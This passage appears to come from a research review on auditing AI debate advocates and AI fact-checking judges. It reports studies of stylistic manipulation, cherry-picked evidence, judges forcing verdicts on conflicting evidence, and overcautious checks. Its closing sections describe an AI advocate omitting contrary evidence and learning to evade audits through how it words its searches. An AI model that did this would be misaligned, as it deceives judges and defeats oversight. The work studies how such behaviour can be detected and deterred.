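Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could help one side. Two AI advocates argued over who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or keep returning to an early point. They did this equally for the side that was right and the side that was wrong.

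Among 369 human judges, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen rewrite might have had less effect.

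A judge can reduce the influence of style by asking each side for a plain list of documents and results before reading any arguments. It is hard to use jargon to make an entry such as "600 patients, no difference in relapse" more persuasive.

#### Both sides get equal space for unequal evidence

A rival can also create false balance. Suppose there are ten documents, each with the same weight as in the earlier three-document example, and each advocate can find all of them. The table shows how confident a judge would be in the claim after taking the documents the advocates present at face value.

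| Documents that exist | Judge sees all ten | Lone advocate shows three | Each side shows up to three | Each side shows up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for, 3 against | 97% | 93% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 for, 7 against | 3% | 93% | 50% | 16% |

When each advocate can show at most three documents, adding a rival keeps the judge from making a serious mistake if most documents oppose the claim. But if most documents support it, a lone advocate would leave the judge close to the right answer, and adding a rival moves the judge back to even odds. Even a judge who reasons perfectly learns nothing from seeing three documents on each side, because this happens about 62% of the time whether the claim is true or false.

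Giving both sides more space helps because the side with less evidence runs out first. Requiring both to report their counts, as the disclosure rule does, would also help.

### What the advocates had to work with

None of the AI debate experiments above let the advocates search for documents:

- Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues gave both advocates a fixed story that the judge had not read. Kenton and colleagues did much the same with an article in three of their nine tasks.
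- Rahman and colleagues gave the advocates a fixed selection of web sources, which the judges did not see.
- Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a case summary, and the judges saw the same facts.
- Carro and colleagues gave the advocates no documents, and Elasky and colleagues gave them a problem that the judge could also see.

The experiment by Lind and colleagues came closest to a search, because students decided how many facts to buy. But they could not choose which facts to look for, so the experiment tested effort and disclosure but not how students would word a query.

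*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system in which two AI advocates argue before an AI moderator. When the evidence came from an automatic search, the search finished before the debate began and both advocates received the same results. The system was 1.8% more accurate than earlier methods with this evidence and 3.0% more accurate with evidence that human fact-checkers had chosen.

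An opposing advocate can help even when both sides have the same evidence, by pointing out something the first reader overlooked. A system described by He and colleagues, which did not use debate, relied on a 2008 figure of 36% to reject the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in cities, although it had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52%. An advocate for the claim would have had a strong reason to point out the newer source.

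*SAMVAD*, the simulated Indian court, lets opposing advocates search, but its evaluation did not count omissions. We therefore still don't know how many omitted documents an opposing advocate would recover from a live search.

### Running a rival search

These results suggest the following procedure for treatment X:

1. The rival uses a different model and search engine if possible, and runs its first searches before reading the advocate's brief.
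2. It then reads the brief and searches for evidence on the advocate's strongest points.
3. It submits a list of relevant trials that the advocate omitted, with each trial's main result copied word for word, and one short critique.
4. The advocate replies once, discussing only the trials on that list.
5. The judge opens the trials that the two sides still dispute, then decides.

The advocate needs a chance to reply because the rival can mislead the judge too. Suppose the rival lists 16 unfavourable trials, including the one with 600 patients. The advocate answers that four of them used half the normal dose, and the judge checks those four and agrees. That leaves 12 relevant trials that the judge would not have known about without the rival.

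The main extra work is a second search and brief, plus the judge's time to read and check both sides. Reading two advocates need not take longer than questioning one. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debates between people were 68% as long as consultancies because judges reached a decision sooner.

A rival's list cannot replace a reference pool, because the rival has no reason to mention trials that favour the advocate's side but that the advocate overlooked. To count those too, the auditor needs the full results of both advocates' searches, including documents neither side cited.

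## Turning audit findings into a verdict

After an audit, the judge should decide separately what to conclude about the claim and what to do about the advocate, because an advocate can cherry-pick evidence in defence of a true claim.

Suppose there are 40 trials of treatment X, 30 favourable and ten unfavourable, and the advocate cites ten, all favourable. A random draw of ten would all be favourable only about 3.5% of the time. The search record also shows that the advocate skipped eight unfavourable trials whose snippets revealed their results. The advocate clearly selected its evidence, but three-quarters of the trials still support the treatment. A judge who rejected the claim to punish the advocate could deprive patients of a medicine that works. Conversely, an advocate could cite everything a neutral search returned and still be defending a false claim.

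If a judge knows nothing else, an advocate's omission of contrary evidence is weak evidence against its claim. Suppose advocates omit contrary evidence in 90% of cases where their claim is false and 60% of cases where it is true. An omission then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds, which moves a judge from 50% to 40%. But once the judge has the omitted documents and can weigh them directly, also lowering the odds because they were omitted would usually count the same evidence twice.

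### Deciding the claim again

The judge should set the brief aside and base the verdict on the reference pool. A judge who has not read the brief is better still, since people tend to discount selected evidence too little.

The first auditor of treatment X found 36 trials, 16 favourable and 20 unfavourable. The earlier probabilities of a favourable trial were 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. With these, the likelihood ratio is about 0.03, compared with 880 for the advocate's list taken at face value. The auditor also estimated that about five trials were missing. The ratio would rise to 2.3 if all five were favourable and fall to about 0.0005 if all five were unfavourable. The judge should report this range along with the verdict.

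But the ratio compares only two possibilities, and neither fits these trials well. The judge would expect about 25 favourable trials if the claim were true and 11 if it were false. The actual count of 16 suggests that the trials may not all be testing the same thing. If most of the favourable trials kept patients on the treatment and most of the unfavourable ones stopped it early, the judge could accept a narrower claim, that treatment X prevents relapse while patients keep taking it.

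Experiments on automated fact-checking suggest that better evidence improves verdicts. When Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues replaced the documents that systems had retrieved with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, 2026). This gain probably overstates what a reference pool can achieve, because the annotators had picked evidence that settled the question. Poor evidence can also be worse than none. On a set of social-media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate when given documents from a keyword search than when given only the claim.

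A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a small model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

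The same model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when it received identical requests a second time. An auditor should therefore run an AI judge more than once and look closely at any claim on which its verdict changes.

### Verdicts other than yes and no

The evidence may justify neither accepting nor rejecting a claim. AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have investigated, has two further verdicts for such cases, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The table applies all four AVeriTeC verdicts to the claim that treatment X prevents relapse.

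| What the reference pool contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 30 favourable and 10 unfavourable trials, with most of the large trials favourable | Supported |
| 4 favourable and 36 unfavourable trials | Refuted |
| 16 favourable and 20 unfavourable trials, with large, well-run trials on both sides | Conflicting evidence |
| 2 favourable trials and 1 unfavourable trial, all small | Not enough evidence |

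A verdict of "not enough evidence" is a reason to search further or wait for new trials. If the verdict is "conflicting evidence", the judge already has good evidence on both sides, so more searching may not resolve the conflict. Calling the evidence conflicting because of a few weak contrary trials would create false balance.

The AVeriTeC label also covers claims that are true only because of the facts the speaker chose. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who said in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. An advocate for this claim could accurately cite the 2007 and 2017 figures and leave out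 the 2018 estimate.

Early AI systems almost never used this label correctly. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024) describes a system that came third in a 2024 contest. With GPT-4o, it chose the right verdict for 72% of claims in a development set, but the team's prototypes had F1 scores near zero on the conflicting class. The team tried and failed to train a separate model to recognise such claims, partly because fewer than 7% of the training examples had the label.

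The 2025 contest limited teams to models they could run on a single graphics card. A system earned credit only if it retrieved adequate evidence and gave the right verdict. The average score was 0.28 on refuted claims, 0.22 on supported claims and 0.02 on claims with conflicting evidence. Two of the seven systems scored 0.06 on the conflicting class and the other five scored zero. Only 17 of the 1,000 test claims had this label, so 0.06 amounts to about one claim. Akhtar and colleagues note that some teams dropped the rare labels, which lowers the overall score only slightly when about 72% of the claims are false.

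### AI judges that pick a side anyway

Those systems had to find their own evidence, so they may have missed one side of it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), Haoran Xu controlled for this by giving AI judges the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected. The test had 285 claims: 150 conflicting, 35 with too little evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. In the instructions, Xu described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all with the answer "conflicting".

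Even so, the four judges returned "supported" or "refuted" on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. The table also shows two variations, one that gave only a brief description of each verdict and one that had the judge list the evidence for each side before deciding.

| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting claims | With brief descriptions only | After listing both sides | Picked a side with too little evidence |
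|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

The judges correctly answered "conflicting" on 37% to 72% of these claims. That is far better than the contest systems did, but the judges were given the evidence and much fuller instructions. The last column shows that they also picked a side when there was too little evidence, so conflicting evidence is not the only cause of this error. Those rates are imprecise because they come from only 35 claims.

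On a second set of 100 conflicting claims, built by joining contradictory sentences from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, the judges picked a side 24% to 38% of the time. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a newer sentence can correct an older one. The judges' ranking also changed, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b going from the highest rate on AVeriTeC to the lowest on this set.

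#### Seeing the conflict without acting on it

Xu then asked each judge, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both important support for the claim and important evidence against it. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They rarely saw conflict where there was none, answering yes on 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the supported and refuted claims they had judged correctly.

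The other two judges failed a check Xu had set in advance. They recognised a conflict in only 56% and 54% of the cases they had themselves called conflicting, so their answers to the new question were too unreliable to use.

Terra and Sonnet, then, often went wrong between the evidence and the verdict. But the new question pointed them to conflict in the evidence, so their answers show what they could detect when prompted. They may not have taken it into account in their first verdicts. Listing the evidence first did not eliminate the problem either. When Terra still picked a side after making its list, the list contained evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. For Sonnet, the figure was 23 of 33.

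#### Remedies and their costs

Fuller instructions helped every judge, as the table shows. Listing both sides helped three of the four, but Terra's improvement was smaller than it looked. Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting.

Xu tested further remedies on a panel of three older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini:

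| Rule for returning "supported" or "refuted" | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Right on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| A majority votes for it | 18.7% | 78% |
| No judge votes "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
| The panel's average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| A separate model finds no mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| The last two rules together | 6.0% | 56% |

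Majority voting hid some useful dissent. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel picked a side, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick one. An auditor should therefore see the individual votes.

The panel's confidence was a poor indicator of whether it should have picked a side. It averaged 0.90 when the panel wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to pick one. On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the panel answered "refuted" with 0.96 confidence, although the evidence contradicted the claim for healthy people but mentioned a possible effect of prolonged N95 use on patients with lung disease.

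Every rule that reduced one error increased another, so the best choice depends on how serious each error is. In one of Xu's scoring schemes, a correct verdict earns 1 point, withholding a verdict loses 1, an ordinary wrong verdict loses 3, and picking a side on a conflicting claim loses 5. The panel averaged −0.16 points per claim with majority voting and +0.03 with the strictest rule. The strictest rule's advantage disappears if the penalty for picking a side on a conflicting claim is no larger than for any other wrong verdict.

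Too much caution also produces wrong answers. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested could return "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge's reply passed several automatic checks. It wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and in 33 of these the judge had all the evidence it needed. The judge declined to decide in 15 cases, and the checks overturned its verdict in 18. On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, below the 66% that a system would have scored by answering "refuted" every time.

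#### How far to trust the labels

All of Xu's figures depend on AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels being correct, and some of those labels are questionable. For example, many readers would accept "refuted" as the verdict on face masks and treat the point about lung disease as a minor qualification.

Xu began a check in which two people independently reviewed 20 claims using the same written rules. One reviewer thought three claims had a conflict worth preserving and the other thought two did, but they chose none of the same claims. Xu did not carry out the main review, and says that no human has confirmed any rate in the study. The finding that two judges ignored conflicts they could describe depends less on the labels than the exact rates do, although Xu used the labels to choose the cases.

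In the same exercise, one person read the 20 claims without their evidence and found nine too vague to be true or false. Four gave no date or period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without defining them. The judge should therefore make the claim precise before concluding that the evidence conflicts. Trials may disagree on whether "treatment X works" but agree on whether "treatment X reduces relapse within twelve months".

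### What a flag says about the advocate

When an audit flags a brief as selective, the judge also has to decide what to do about the advocate. The flag is more likely to be right when selective briefs are common.

Suppose 20% of briefs are selective, and the audit flags 80% of those and 10% of the fair ones. Of 1,000 briefs, 200 are selective and the audit flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 fair briefs. The chance that a flag is right is therefore

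160 ÷ (160 + 80) = 2/3

The same audit gives very different results when selective briefs are rarer or more common:

| Share of briefs that are selective | Correct flags per 1,000 briefs | False alarms per 1,000 briefs | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

These error rates are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured them for audits of AI advocates. The real rates could be much worse. In Xu's study, the model that looked for mixed evidence caught 46% of the cases where the panel had wrongly picked a side, and wrongly flagged 21% of supported and refuted claims. If an audit for selection had those rates and 20% of briefs were selective, only about 35% of its flags would be correct.

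A two-in-three chance of guilt justifies asking the advocate to explain its omissions, but if the judge excluded every flagged advocate, one in three of those excluded would be innocent. If a second check had the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, a second flag would raise the chance of guilt from 67% to 94%. A balance check and a reading of the search record might have nearly unrelated errors. Two balance checks with the same reference pool would not, because they would share any gaps in the pool.

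### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters omissions only if the advocate expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from leaving evidence out. Suppose that omitting contrary evidence raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The judge audits 10% of briefs, and an audit catches 60% of omissions, fewer than before because the advocate may try to hide them. The advocate gains 0.15 times the reward for winning and pays the penalty 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of the time, so the penalty has to exceed

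0.15 ÷ 0.06 = 2.5 times the reward for winning

More frequent audits allow smaller penalties:

| Share of briefs audited | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

Deciding the claim again on the reference pool does little by itself to deter an advocate from omitting evidence. If the new decision removes the advantage gained from an omission whenever an audit catches it, the advocate still keeps that advantage 94% of the time, and the penalty needed to deter omissions falls only from 2.5 to 2.35 times the reward.

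False alarms increase the penalty needed, because honest advocates are sometimes penalized too. If audits also flag 10% of fair briefs, an honest advocate is penalized 1% of the time. Omitting evidence then raises the risk of a penalty by five percentage points instead of six, so the penalty has to exceed three times the reward.

An AI advocate has no money to lose, so a developer can instead subtract the penalty from the model's reward during training, which puts both in the same units. After training, the model will not learn from a penalty, but the company that runs it may fix the problem to avoid losing customers. Frequent audits are also practical during training, because a developer can build reference pools once for a few hundred questions and audit every practice brief on those questions. The developer can then use a small penalty that the model encounters often.

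### Side effects of penalties

#### Padding

Penalties give an advocate another reason to pad its list with small, weak contrary trials. Fact-checking contests have had a similar problem. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that systems could raise their evidence scores in the 2024 contest by repeating evidence. To avoid rewarding volume, the organisers of the 2025 contest counted only the first ten items from each system.

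Limiting the length of the list can also lead a system to fill it with weak items. Ullrich and colleagues' 2024 system could submit up to ten questions and usually produced all ten, but the last ones were often redundant or unrelated to the claim. An auditor who sets a limit therefore still needs the balance check's comparison of patient numbers.

#### Timid advocacy

A large penalty can also discourage honest advocates from making a strong case. Suppose an honest advocate could avoid all false alarms by citing as many unfavourable trials as favourable ones, but this would lower its chance of winning by five percentage points. If the penalty is three times the reward, the advocate loses an average of 0.01 × 3 = 3% of the reward to false alarms, so it has no reason to weaken its case. If the penalty is ten times the reward, it loses 10%, and would do better to present a strong case as an even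 dispute.

Running more audits is therefore safer than raising the penalty far above what deterrence requires. The judge can also penalise only breaches of the disclosure rule, so that advocates can argue forcefully without risking a penalty.

#### Learning to avoid the audit

Training against an audit may teach the advocate to select evidence in ways the audit does not cover. Even if the penalty covers everything in the search results, as the disclosure rule does, the advocate can learn to write queries that return fewer contrary documents. In Mahmud and colleagues' game, full verification led senders to make a similar change, from lying to omitting, without any training.

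A developer can test whether an advocate has merely learned to avoid being flagged by keeping one kind of audit out of training. In the example with 1,000 briefs, the audit flagged 240, or 24%. Suppose training with penalties reduces this to 10%, the rate the developer would expect if every brief were fair. If a separate audit with similar error rates but different search engines and human readers still flags 24%, the advocate has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first audit. The developer should not then train on the second audit's results, because the advocate could learn to avoid that one too.
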